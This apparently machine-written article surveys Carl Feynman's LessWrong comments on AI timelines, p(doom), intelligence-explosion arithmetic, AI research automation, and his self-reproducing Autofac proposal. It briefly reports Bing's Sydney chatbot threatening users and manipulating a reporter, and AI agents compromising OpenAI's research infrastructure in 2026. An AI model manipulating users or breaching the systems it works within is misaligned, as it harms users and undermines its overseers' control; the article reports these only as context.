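# Carl Feynman's LessWrong writing on AI timelines, alignment and existential risk

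## Who Carl Feynman is and why he stopped working on AI

Carl Feynman (born 1962), son of the physicist Richard Feynman, is an American engineer who has worked for more than four decades on chips, large parallel computers, robots and artificial intelligence. He comments under his own name on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, where most of his writing about the future of AI appears. He is not a safety researcher by profession, but he helped build AI systems and knew some of the people who first worried about them. After Microsoft released a chatbot that alarmed him, he asked his employer to take him off AI work.

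Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Feynman once told a newcomer to LessWrong not to worry about whether a given system "is AGI", because the concept is ill-defined. He thought it more useful to ask what current models still could not do, chiefly long tasks in the real world, and whether that would last. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers, or humanity, intend. People who doubt it will be solved in time often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Feynman's was 43% in mid-2025. For years hardly anyone outside the field and forums like LessWrong paid attention to such numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate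 breaks containment* (2026) described the panic in September 2026 when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

### An engineer among the Extropians

Feynman's forum profile lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy and linguistics and a master's in electrical engineering and computer science, both from MIT. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he took up philosophy as a rebellious teenager. It left more room for electives than any other subject, and he took many of them in electrical engineering. He started on AI in graduate school.

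*Doom Debates* describes him as a career-long AI engineer, which is a little stronger than his own account. His profile lists electronics, computer architecture, optics, robotics and software, but not AI. He told Shapira that AI was one of several things he had done. For much of the past two decades he worked on a programming language that his employer develops and sells. The company mainly processes large amounts of data for other businesses. So he has worked on AI himself, but his employer was never one of the companies racing to build the most capable models.

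Around 1992 he found the Extropians, a loose circle of technological optimists who discussed life extension, molecular machines, and minds better than human ones. Later in the decade, Eliezer Yudkowsky turned up on a mailing list Feynman belonged to. Feynman took him for a graduate student, then learned he was a teenager. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong and became the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

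Neither man held that view at first. In 2001 Yudkowsky had a plan to build an AI, and the two discussed by telephone whether Feynman should join. Feynman was "gung ho on it for a while", he told Shapira, until his wife talked him out of it. He now considers that a lucky escape. He remembers the change in view as gradual. The group would notice one thing that could go wrong and resolve to avoid it, then notice another, until there was "the whole cloudy sky of things that would go wrong."

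His dates for this shift vary. In the 2025 interview he said he concluded around 2003 that catastrophe was a real possibility. In an October 2024 comment he said he had known of the danger since the turn of the century. Both statements can be true, since he could have known of the danger and still been keen to build AI, as he apparently was in 2001. But both are recollections from more than twenty years later.

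### Sydney

For about two decades after 2003, Feynman kept working on AI because he thought the danger was far off and that AI was a good thing to build until the danger came near. He took the chatbot Sydney as the sign that it had.

Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it added to its search engine Bing. In long conversations it could turn hostile or obsessive. It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened users who had published its hidden instructions. Feynman's comment of October 2024 dates this episode to 2022. Microsoft tested versions of the chatbot on some users before launching the new Bing in February 2023, but the notorious conversations date from that month. Feynman therefore most likely decided to stop in early 2023, some twenty months before he wrote about it.

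He told Shapira that Sydney was really trying to do bad things and failed only through incompetence. If it got a little smarter, he thought, it would have the same bad intentions without the incompetence. He offered to keep working on data processing for his employers but not on the AI parts, and they agreed.

The argument assumes that competence would come quickly, which it did, and that the bad behaviour would survive the increase in competence. Feynman has shifted on the second premise. By 2025 he was telling Shapira that alignment looked "a lot more possible than I imagined", and that he was impressed by how far AI had come without gross misalignment. A system that acts out a hostile character with enough skill could do the same damage as one that is actually hostile, so it matters less than it might seem whether Sydney was really "trying" or was acting out a kind of character from its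 training text. Still, Sydney was weak evidence about what later and more carefully trained systems would do.

Feynman gave up little when he stopped working on AI. He kept his job and still used AI tools in his own programming. He also tried to talk friends out of AI work, and wrote that this was about all he could do. After that he decided not to worry about things he couldn't affect. He reports being cheerful, invests for his retirement and looks forward to getting another dog.

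### The exchange with Drake Thomas

In October 2024 Feynman compared his decision with that of Drake Thomas, who had chosen to do capabilities work, which makes AI models more powerful. Thomas had worked in quantitative finance and then on independent alignment research before joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. There he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He had posted an open offer on LessWrong to talk with anyone deciding whether to take a capabilities job. In a footnote he said he hoped to have the virtue of Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. Thomas admired Rotblat's habit of noticing when his original reason for working on a project had changed.

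Feynman asked whether the offer extended to someone who had already worked out his answer and quit. Thomas replied that it did, and that he too had mostly settled the question and was now watching for new evidence or events that might change his mind. Feynman wrote back that their thinking seemed very similar, except that he had decided to stop earlier.

He conceded that, with hindsight, he could safely have gone on working on AI until then, and that someone inside a major lab would be better placed to see when the risks began to outweigh the benefits. He himself had watched from Boston, at a company that used AI as one tool among several.

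He also invoked "death with dignity", a phrase from a LessWrong post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain to lose, and suggested that people judge an action by whether it improved the odds at all, rather than by whether it would save the world. He measured dignity in the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that effort still counts when success is very unlikely. Moving the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 earns as much dignity as moving them from 1:4 to 1:2, since both are doublings. Feynman says he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, so he had less need of the idea. It still suits his situation, because he could prefer not to have helped even though one engineer leaving the AI side of a data-processing company was never going to change the outcome.

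Thomas described a long list of pros, cons and considerations that might point either way, and didn't claim to have a neat argument for staying. Working at Anthropic allows safety research on more powerful models, but the lab's advances may leak to competitors, and its presence may speed up the race among American companies. He had concluded that joining would probably reduce the risk of extinction on balance. Beating China made up less than a tenth of his reasoning. He also thought the stakes were so large that work that did even slightly more good than harm was often better than the alternatives.

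Lab staff have a better view than outsiders because they see unreleased models, internal test results, and how managers behave when safety costs money. But they also have reasons not to draw the conclusion. In a later comment, Thomas listed pressures on his own judgement: his social surroundings, a stable and high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of having inside information. He thought his shares in the company mattered very little by comparison, and he had made a binding pledge to give half of them to charity. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's post about his own move to the company, argued that people with influence over risk assessment at such companies should ideally hold no stake in them.

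Two of Thomas's other remarks weaken Feynman's concession. Thomas admitted that he had put much less work into looking at alternatives since accepting the job, arguably too little. Watching for the moment to leave only helps if one keeps looking. He also thought that if Anthropic went wrong, the cause would probably be well-meaning leaders with biased beliefs, or reports that flattered the company without anyone intending to deceive. Colleagues who share the bias would have trouble spotting it.

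A remark Feynman made in 2025 lends some support to the case for stopping early. Asked when humanity would pass the point of no return, he told Shapira that it might already have done so, because one can only detect such a point afterwards. He was talking about the world, not careers, but similar reasoning applies to leaving AI work. If it is hard to recognise the moment when the work becomes too dangerous, a person who waits for clear evidence will tend to leave late. Someone who leaves too early gives up some useful work, though in Feynman's case not much.

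Feynman's decision to stop working on AI doesn't imply that everyone should. Someone at a leading lab has more influence over whether the models become more or less dangerous, and reaches a wider audience by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public post, which according to Axios caused the sudden public interest in the odds of extinction. Feynman's departure from AI work went unnoticed until he mentioned it.

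### What his expertise can settle

Feynman has also used his background to answer Beff Jezos, the online persona of Guillaume Verdon. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* introduces Verdon as a physicist and applied mathematician in quantum computing whose joke account started a movement. The movement, effective accelerationism, advocates advancing technology, including AI, as fast as possible. As Shapira recalled about a year later, Jezos had said that only people with a deep technical background could understand the question of AI doom, and had listed seven subjects they would need. Feynman replied in the thread that he knew all seven and that the doom argument was consistent with them. In the interview, he could name only two of them, thermodynamics and topos theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

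This works as a reply to Jezos. If his claim is that people fear AI only because they don't know enough science, one well-trained engineer who fears it is a counterexample.

It supports the argument itself much less. Saying that a prediction "checks out" against thermodynamics means that it is physically possible, and many physically possible things never happen. Thermodynamics implies that a planet covered in computers would have to get rid of a lot of heat, but it can't be used to predict what goals a trained AI system will have, or whether governments will step in before anyone builds such a planet. P(doom) depends mostly on those two questions, and no one has formal training in answering them.

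People with comparable training also reach the opposite conclusion. The LessWrong essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* opens with much the same credential. Its author claims to have studied neuroscience, deep learning and graphics-chip programming extensively, and to have more of the knowledge needed to evaluate Yudkowsky's claims than most people do. The essay then argues against Yudkowsky's prediction, so a reader who wanted to defer to an expert would have to choose which expert to trust.

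Feynman's experience does carry weight on narrower matters, such as how long engineering projects take, what machines can make, and how much of a researcher's day goes on building tools. Even here there is reason for caution, because he admits to a 40-year habit of predicting technologies decades too early. Nanotechnology is probably the clearest case. He told Shapira he was "all about the nanotech back in the 90s". The habit is relevant to his 2024 proposal for a self-reproducing machine and to the 20% chance he once gave to superintelligence arriving between January and August 2026.

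His errors about AI have not all been in the same direction. When he signed up to have his brain frozen at death, about ten years before the interview, he expected to wake in the 22nd century. By 2025 he thought he might need the arrangement for only a few more years. So one can't correct his AI forecasts just by adding a few decades.

### The written record

His profile lists a single post, *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine*, from 7 August 2024. The rest of his writing there is comments, many of them on subjects other than AI, such as orca brains, the Antarctic Treaty, the quartz crucibles used in chipmaking, and a good hill for sledding. His comments on AI are usually replies of a paragraph or two, and he seldom returns to a point to refine it.

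Most of Feynman's relevant comments date from mid-2024 to early 2025. He then recorded an interview with Shapira at LessOnline, a 2025 conference for LessWrong readers and writers. Doom Debates published it on 4 July 2025 as *Carl Feynman, AI Engineer & Son of Richard Feynman* (2025). It is the fullest statement of his views on catastrophe, but Shapira describes many of the scenarios himself and Feynman often just agrees. In a later comment on his p(doom), Feynman mentions a statement by prominent people against building superintelligence, probably the one published in October 2025, which would date the comment to that month or later. His arguments about AI therefore come mainly from 2024 and 2025, and his opinions may have changed by late 2026.

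## How soon he expected superintelligence

On 24 December 2024 Feynman gave a 20% chance that superintelligence would arrive between January and August 2026, followed shortly by "paradise or mass death". He called this a guess and didn't say how he would spread the other 80%. He was answering Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, who had asked for the strongest arguments that AGI was very close and complained that people who expected it within five years mostly cited intuition or the confidence of lab employees. Feynman remarked that nobody else in the thread had proposed so short a timeline. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI had even odds of existing was 23 or 92 years, depending on how the question was worded.

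### The arithmetic

Feynman based his date of 2026 on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so that each improvement arrives sooner than the last. He assumed that human researchers working alone double the ability of AI systems every two years. Once AI did half the work, the doubling time would fall to one year. The AI would then be twice as capable, so the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on until the software was as good as the hardware allowed.

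After the one-year doubling, the remaining doublings take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … months, a total that approaches 12 months but never passes it. The whole process therefore takes two years from the moment AI does half the work.

Feynman thought the one-year doubling was already under way. If it was nearly over at the end of 2024, the final 12 months would end around January 2026, as he says. If it was half over, another six months had to pass first, which gives June 2026. Feynman wrote August, which fits only if about a third of the year had passed. This error is small compared with the other uncertainties. He never defined the "capacities" that were supposed to double, and the tenth of the accelerating doublings would have to take less than nine hours.

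He admitted that the argument was "as old as the hills" and that its prediction had never come true. He raised it again because he thought he could see it happening. He wrote that for at least six months, AI assistants had roughly doubled the speed of software development at his company, and he assumed the AI labs were getting the same benefit. Better models also seemed to him to be coming out faster, though he called this subjective and debatable.

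Another commenter asked whether a doubling was the consensus view, having seen people put the gain at 10% at best. Feynman replied that he had measured it on three pieces of computer-vision programming, each an hour or two long, doing each by hand and then again with AI. He had no references, and conceded that the result might not apply to AI programming in general. The test probably overstated the gain, since he had already solved each problem by hand before he used AI. Three short tasks are also weak evidence about work that takes a team months.

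The same commenter pointed out that the labs' flagship models were running late, and that anonymous insiders reported diminishing returns from making models bigger. Feynman had heard the same from a friend inside a major lab. He answered that progress needn't come from size. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were trained to reason at length before answering, showed how much the labs could gain in other ways.

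He was right about that. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that after the first stage of training, o3 predicted unseen text about as well as the older GPT-4o, yet it scored 149 on a scale of general capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

He was also right that progress had quickened. The research group Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster. It found acceleration in three of the four measures it compared, at about the time reasoning models appeared. But Feynman probably misread the cause, because the labs had found a better training method, which can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

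### The weaknesses he listed

Two of the three things Feynman said could delay the explosion were a government ban on using AI to develop AI and the possibility that the managers of every major lab might "spontaneously not be so foolish" as to continue. No government imposed such a ban before his window closed, but OpenAI showed a little restraint. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report the company published in September, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models after staff discovered on 20 July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to its Astra models by 59% in a week, but researchers shifted work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September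 for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Restricting one model for a few weeks delays an intelligence explosion very little, because the lab uses its chips and researchers for other work.

Feynman's more serious worry was that the model assumes each doubling of ability doubles research speed, which he called unsupported. The forecast is very sensitive to this assumption. If each doubling of ability multiplies research speed by r instead of two, the rest of the explosion takes 12/(r − 1) months after the one-year doubling. With r = 2, that is the 12 months Feynman used. With r = 1.5 it is two years, and with r = 1.25 it is four. With r = 1, ability keeps doubling once a year and there is no explosion.

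He had observed that each generation of AI could handle longer tasks before it went "off the rails". He thought the systems of the time could do an hour or two of human work, and that the next generation might manage four hours. This guess held up well. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, cites 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

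AI's ability to do longer tasks doesn't translate directly into faster research. If AI does half the work in almost no time, research goes twice as fast. Each further doubling requires AI to automate half of whatever people still do, bringing its share to three quarters, then seven eighths, and the remaining tasks will tend to be the hardest to automate. Sotala raised a version of this in the thread, saying that an AI learning to run a startup might have to run a real one and wait years for the result, and even then it would be hard to tell which decisions had mattered. Other commenters thought the labs had a greater shortage of computing power for experiments than of people to program them. A later comment by Feynman also points towards a smaller r. He recalled that a fixed model's ability to solve problems grows roughly with the logarithm of its reasoning time, so each equal improvement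 takes twice as much thinking as the last.

His remaining worry was hardware. Even if AI could design a chip instantly, it would take more than a year to make the masks, print the circuits, test them and start mass production. Any superintelligence in mid-2026 would therefore have to run on chips whose design was almost finished at the end of 2024. If it needed vastly more computation than existing models, it would have to wait for later chips, which Feynman thought would take humans years to build, or hours with nanotechnology.

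He doubted that this would matter much. Models had recently stopped growing in size and training data, engineers kept getting more out of the same computation, and people become intelligent with far less data than AI models use. He put human-level thought at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one leading AI chip could do at the time. He was agreeing with another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, and acknowledged that reasonable people disagreed.

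As someone else in the thread pointed out, Ajeya Cotra had used the same median estimate in an influential report that Helm-Burger criticised for making AGI look too distant. Cotra had added a large allowance because existing algorithms seemed much less efficient than the brain, so the argument was about how fast algorithms would improve. Epoch AI finds that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls several times over each year, perhaps tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. That supports Feynman's view that hardware wasn't the main obstacle. Around the time of the thread, he wrote that the brain's capacity mattered much less than it used to, because it was no longer the only intelligent system anyone could measure. Researchers could now study how the skills of near-human AIs varied with computing power.

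### Whether AGI needs new ideas

Feynman had an exchange in the thread with Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AGI safe. It grew out of a forecast by Eli Lifland, who expected AI to master a set of research-engineering tasks and, within a few years, to speed up progress in AI algorithms about fivefold. Byrnes objected that those tasks didn't require new concepts. If AGI depended on new concepts that AI couldn't yet come up with, automating the easier research might not bring AGI much closer.

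Byrnes offered AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of foundational work. It combined self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, with a search that samples possible moves and neural networks of a type first used on images. Feynman replied that game-playing programs had already used all three. He credited DeepMind with combining them and finding that the combination worked astonishingly well, which he called "very clever and tasteful engineering". He added that the people who developed each part had followed the ordinary engineering cycle of trying something and publishing the results, and that we remember them because their ideas turned out to be good.

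This undermines a sharp line between science and engineering, but it doesn't show that AI can do the engineering. Choosing which of many old ideas to combine takes taste, which several people in the thread thought AI systems lacked. Feynman also wrote that paradigm shifts happen but that he didn't think any were needed before AGI. He gave no separate argument for this last claim.

Byrnes's other example was belief propagation, a way of working out probabilities when many uncertain things depend on one another. Each variable passes its neighbours a summary of what it implies about them, and they revise their estimates and pass on new summaries. The answers are exact if the links between variables form no loops, and otherwise approximate but often good enough. Byrnes credited the method to Judea Pearl in 1982 and noted that it could have run on a 1960s mainframe, or even an abacus. Since computing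 power hadn't been the obstacle, he doubted that plenty of it, along with automated research assistants, would have produced the method any sooner.

Radford Neal, a statistician and machine-learning researcher, then pointed out that Robert Gallager *had* invented it around 1960. Gallager published it in 1962 as a way to correct errors in transmitted messages. Neal had recognised in 1996 that the two methods were the same. He thought the episode showed how AI might speed up research just by linking known ideas.

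Feynman had come to make the same point and added to it. Gallager had an approximate method but didn't notice that it worked on all sorts of probability problems. Pearl saw the general problem but wanted exact answers, so he kept to trees. The breakthrough was to apply Gallager's approximate method to Pearl's general problem. Feynman wrote that if AGI had existed in the 1960s, a researcher could have assigned a copy of it to read each paper in the literature and report anything useful, and one of the copies would have found Gallager's paper.

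The history weakens Byrnes's example, since the missing step was a connection between two fields and not a wholly new idea. It also supports him a little, because the method was in print for twenty years before Pearl's work and for another fourteen before Neal noticed the match. Gallager himself hadn't seen how widely it applied. A machine that could read Gallager's paper on error correction and recognise a solution to someone else's probability problem would already have much of the insight in question. Feynman's story gives the machine that ability by assuming AGI.

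Byrnes conceded that he had described a spectrum as two separate categories, and that he couldn't say how science differed from engineering within AI. He still thought research ranged from insight to grunt work. He raised the possibility, without predicting it, that AI might be less useful for work closer to the insight end, and that fixing this might itself take insight. As a comparison, he said technology has automated clockmaking far more than haircutting.

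In another comment, from the autumn of 2024, Feynman wrote that people working at the cutting edge of any technology have to build many unoriginal tools. AI that did only this grunt work could still speed up research a good deal, though the benefit would shrink as the grunt work ran out.

He took a similar view of continuous learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. He agreed that language models lacked it but pointed out that other AIs had it. DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself to play games at a superhuman level in hours. Its successor MuZero could learn continuously and carry out fairly complex strategies, though he accepted that its model of the world was much simpler than a language model's. He didn't know how to combine the two, "but if we could, we'd be in trouble."

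When someone proposed training AI managers and programmers against each other, Feynman explained that games are an unusually easy case for this kind of training. Even if two beginners move at random, one eventually wins, and the program can learn from that. If a programmer fails to satisfy a manager, it isn't clear which of them to reward. AlphaZero shows that a machine can learn this way when the score is certain, but whether it can do so without a certain score remains an open and harder problem.

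By September 2024 he thought machines were close to automating AI research. Revising a comment from about four months earlier, he cited o1 and the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposed, ran and wrote up small machine-learning experiments. He wrote that neither could fully automate self-improvement, "but they're close". Two years later OpenAI announced that it had only just reached an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks under human direction. It hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

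### The forecast seen from December 2026

The period covered by Feynman's forecast ended in August 2026 without superintelligence, paradise or mass death. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because an outcome with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five. A 1% forecast did only slightly better. It implied a 99% chance of this result, compared with 80% for Feynman's, a ratio of about 1.24. His mechanism is easier to test than his probability, because the labs have started to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research.

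In his model, the one-year doubling begins when AI does half the work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task here means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real gain may be larger, but Feynman was almost certainly wrong to think that AI's share of AI research had passed half in 2024.

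OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) also describes fast but uneven progress. According to The Rundown AI's summary, agents working without help in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

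In October, agents at OpenAI did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If research speed rose in proportion to labour, it would have increased more than sixfold, but nobody reports anything like that. Feynman worried about this gap between ability and speed.

The results also bear on his dispute with Byrnes. Researchers told OpenAI that the agents still had poor research judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So the boundary Byrnes drew between engineering and insight was real in 2026 but had begun to shift. Some of the agents' worst results also came in difficult engineering, rather than in insight, where Byrnes expected the trouble.

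The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

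Feynman thought in late 2024 that he was seeing the pace double. If METR is right, that process began at least a year later than he thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025. If the one-year doubling started then, Feynman's arithmetic gives October 2027. Mowshowitz uses naive extrapolation to reach a similar date for AI that fully improves itself, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the October 2027 date from Feynman's arithmetic rests on the same unsupported assumption as his original date, and it moves to October 2028 if r = 1.5.

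OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, look even more like an explosion. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code.

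A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power. This fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. AI assistance and a backlog of human ideas could both have contributed, and the loss figures aren't enough to tell how much each did.

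METR's result for Anthropic also has a rival explanation. According to a later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of notes begun in 2024, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later. By the comment's account, nobody attributed the 2024 jump to AI helping with research, though Feynman's Christmas Eve answer came close. In Feynman's model each speedup should lead to another, while a better training method might raise the pace only once. On the sparse data so far, each lab's progress sped up once and then continued at a roughly steady rate.

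## His proposal for a self-reproducing machine

In August 2024, four months before his forecast about software, Feynman published *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, his one long post on LessWrong. It describes an automated workshop called the Autofac, which makes metal parts to order and can also make another Autofac. He had wanted to build such a machine since he was 17.

The idea predates Feynman, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, credits Edward F. Moore with the first known practical proposal, in 1956. The machine's name comes from a Philip K. Dick short story about automated factories that turn out miniature copies of themselves. As a boy, Feynman read about a self-reproducing factory boat in an old *Scientific American*. He returned to the idea a few years before the post but couldn't make the boat's energy supply work, even with the gales of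 the Southern Ocean. He then estimated how long the machine shop below deck would take to copy itself, and was startled to get five weeks.

### The design and the five weeks

The Autofac is a metal shed one metre on each side, weighing about 50 kg. It holds a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and tools for drawing wire, rolling sheet, winding motors and making ball bearings. To copy itself, it takes in 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It builds a second shed against the first and works inside for about a month, leaving a new Autofac and a can of scrap and used lubricant.

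A vision-language model, an AI that handles both images and text, runs the machine, mostly from a remote data center. Feynman thought the models of 2024 could do short manual jobs such as folding laundry but were poor at arithmetic, long-term planning and precise control, so he left those to existing software. A calculator does the arithmetic. Project-planning software keeps the list of thousands of tasks, so the model only has to pick the next one and, if that task fails, add another to fix the problem. Machining software turns the design of a part into movements of the tools. The model itself clamps parts in place, notices when something goes wrong, changes the plan, and asks a person for help when it gets stuck.

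Feynman estimated the copying time from an ordinary machine shop. He took the price of its machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages, which came to about a year of one machinist's work. A professional machinist he asked agreed. He then made three adjustments:

- He divided by five for scale. If the tools are a fifth of the usual size but move at the usual speed, each movement takes a fifth of the time.
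- He divided by four because the machine never sleeps or rests.
- He multiplied by two because the robot is clumsier than a person.

The result is 1 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. If every Autofac copies itself ten times a year, one machine becomes about a thousand (2^10) after one year and about a billion (2^30) after three. He expected each machine to wear out after seven or more copies, but that barely slows the growth, because most machines at any moment are new.

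A modest error in the copying time changes the three-year total enormously:

| Copying time | Machines after 1 year | Machines after 3 years | Time to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1,000 | 1 billion | 3 years |
| 10 weeks | 32 | 33,000 | 6 years |
| 21 weeks | 6 | 180 | 12 years |

A robot that takes four times as long as a machinist, instead of twice as long, moves the plan from the first row to the second. Making the tools smaller doesn't reduce the time the model spends looking and deciding either. Feynman called his machinist-year an overestimate, because the price of a machine also covers transport, marketing and profit. But specialised factories also keep that price down by making screws, bearings and motors with very little labour. He tried to allow for this by adding small machines for those jobs, and admitted he might have forgotten some. Still, even the slowest row eventually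 reaches a billion, so these errors affect his dates more than the basic idea.

### Baffin Island

The inputs to Feynman's machine are, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and all the electronics. He got these proportions by scaling down the US economy, not by adding up a parts list. The "starter pack" of non-steel parts weighs about a kilogram, which matches the 2% but leaves out the three or four kilograms of lubricant.

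The first Autofacs would earn money by making custom parts. Later ones would build windmills and a steel mill, which would use hydrogen to extract iron from hot rock. Feynman estimated that one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, though he had guessed the mill's minimum size. After that, people would only have to send starter packs.

He chose Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic as the site. It is bigger than California, has about 15,000 inhabitants, and is cold, windy and full of bare rock. "I love it; it's perfect," he wrote. He would start with one Autofac. After three years, and using a billion starter packs, he would have a billion Autofacs and about a third of the world's industrial capacity. They could take carbon out of the air, lower the oceans by pumping seawater onto the land to freeze, or make anything that can be built from steel. The last item on his list is to hand control of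 the Autofacs to AI, and he jokes: "I'm sure it will be fine. Nothing can possibly go wrong." The joke also applies to his own design, since an AI in a data center would operate the machines from the start.

He doesn't explain the "third", but it is about right for steel. A billion machines that each consumed 60 kg every five weeks would use about 600 million tonnes a year, and the world makes a little under two billion tonnes of steel a year.

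The electricity is harder to supply. Each Autofac draws 3 kilowatts, so a billion would need 3 terawatts, nearly as much electricity as the whole world uses. That is 7.5 watts per square metre over the 400,000 square kilometres Feynman set aside. Large wind farms average roughly one to three watts per square metre, enough for perhaps 130 to 400 million machines on that land.

Feynman also wrongly wrote that a windmill's power grows as height^5, so he favoured one giant windmill shared by many Autofacs. A commenter pointed out that it grows as about height^2.4, because the area swept by the blades grows with the square of the height, wind speed grows with about the seventh root of the height, and power grows with the cube of wind speed. Doubling the height therefore gives about five times the power, not 32 times, and takes up to eight times the material. Feynman accepted the correction and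 asked why the turbines in the Midwest were so big. The main reason, he learned, is that big turbines need less labour for each unit of energy, though this matters less if robots do the building.

Several commenters objected that an Autofac can't make its own chips, cameras or motor controllers. Feynman replied that he had never claimed it could, and that all the electronics come in the starter pack. One critic accepted this but thought weight was the wrong measure. The critic argued that steel makes up most of the weight because it is easy to work, while most of the value and effort is in the imported parts. Feynman agreed that those parts were worth far more per kilogram.

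The supply of starter packs is a more serious problem for the plan than Feynman acknowledged. The final doubling needs about half a billion packs in five weeks, more than four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. If suppliers could make only 100 million packs a year, the billionth Autofac would arrive after about twelve years instead of three, however fast the machines could copy themselves. Feynman knew the packs had to become much cheaper but didn't discuss how quickly anyone could produce them.

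### The work machinists still do

One commenter had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but operators still had to replace worn cutting edges once or twice a shift, then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. Sometimes they had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. The automatic vehicles meant to carry parts between cells sat unused for ten years. The cells still produced more than manual workers did, and the company made plenty of money.

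Feynman thought this an excellent description of the state of the art. He replied that a mobile pair of robot arms could do everything the operators did, and that programmers could fix each software fault once and apply the fix to all Autofacs. When a person had to solve a problem for one machine, the solution would go back into the model, so that ideally nobody would have to solve it again.

Feynman wrote that problems needing human help must become rarer faster than the machines multiply, or the scheme fails. If the number of machines doubles every five weeks, each one's requests for help have to halve every five weeks just to keep the human workload constant. A billion Autofacs that each asked one question every three years would together ask about 900,000 a day. Feynman said he couldn't prove that problems would become rare fast enough, and called it "a hope and only a hope."

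His condition is stricter than it needs to be, because a growing business can hire more people to answer questions. Suppose the number of different problems grows with the square root of the machines' total running time. A billion machines would then meet new problems about 32,000 times as often as the first one did, which a large support staff might be able to handle. This works only if the model can recognise an old problem in a slightly different form.

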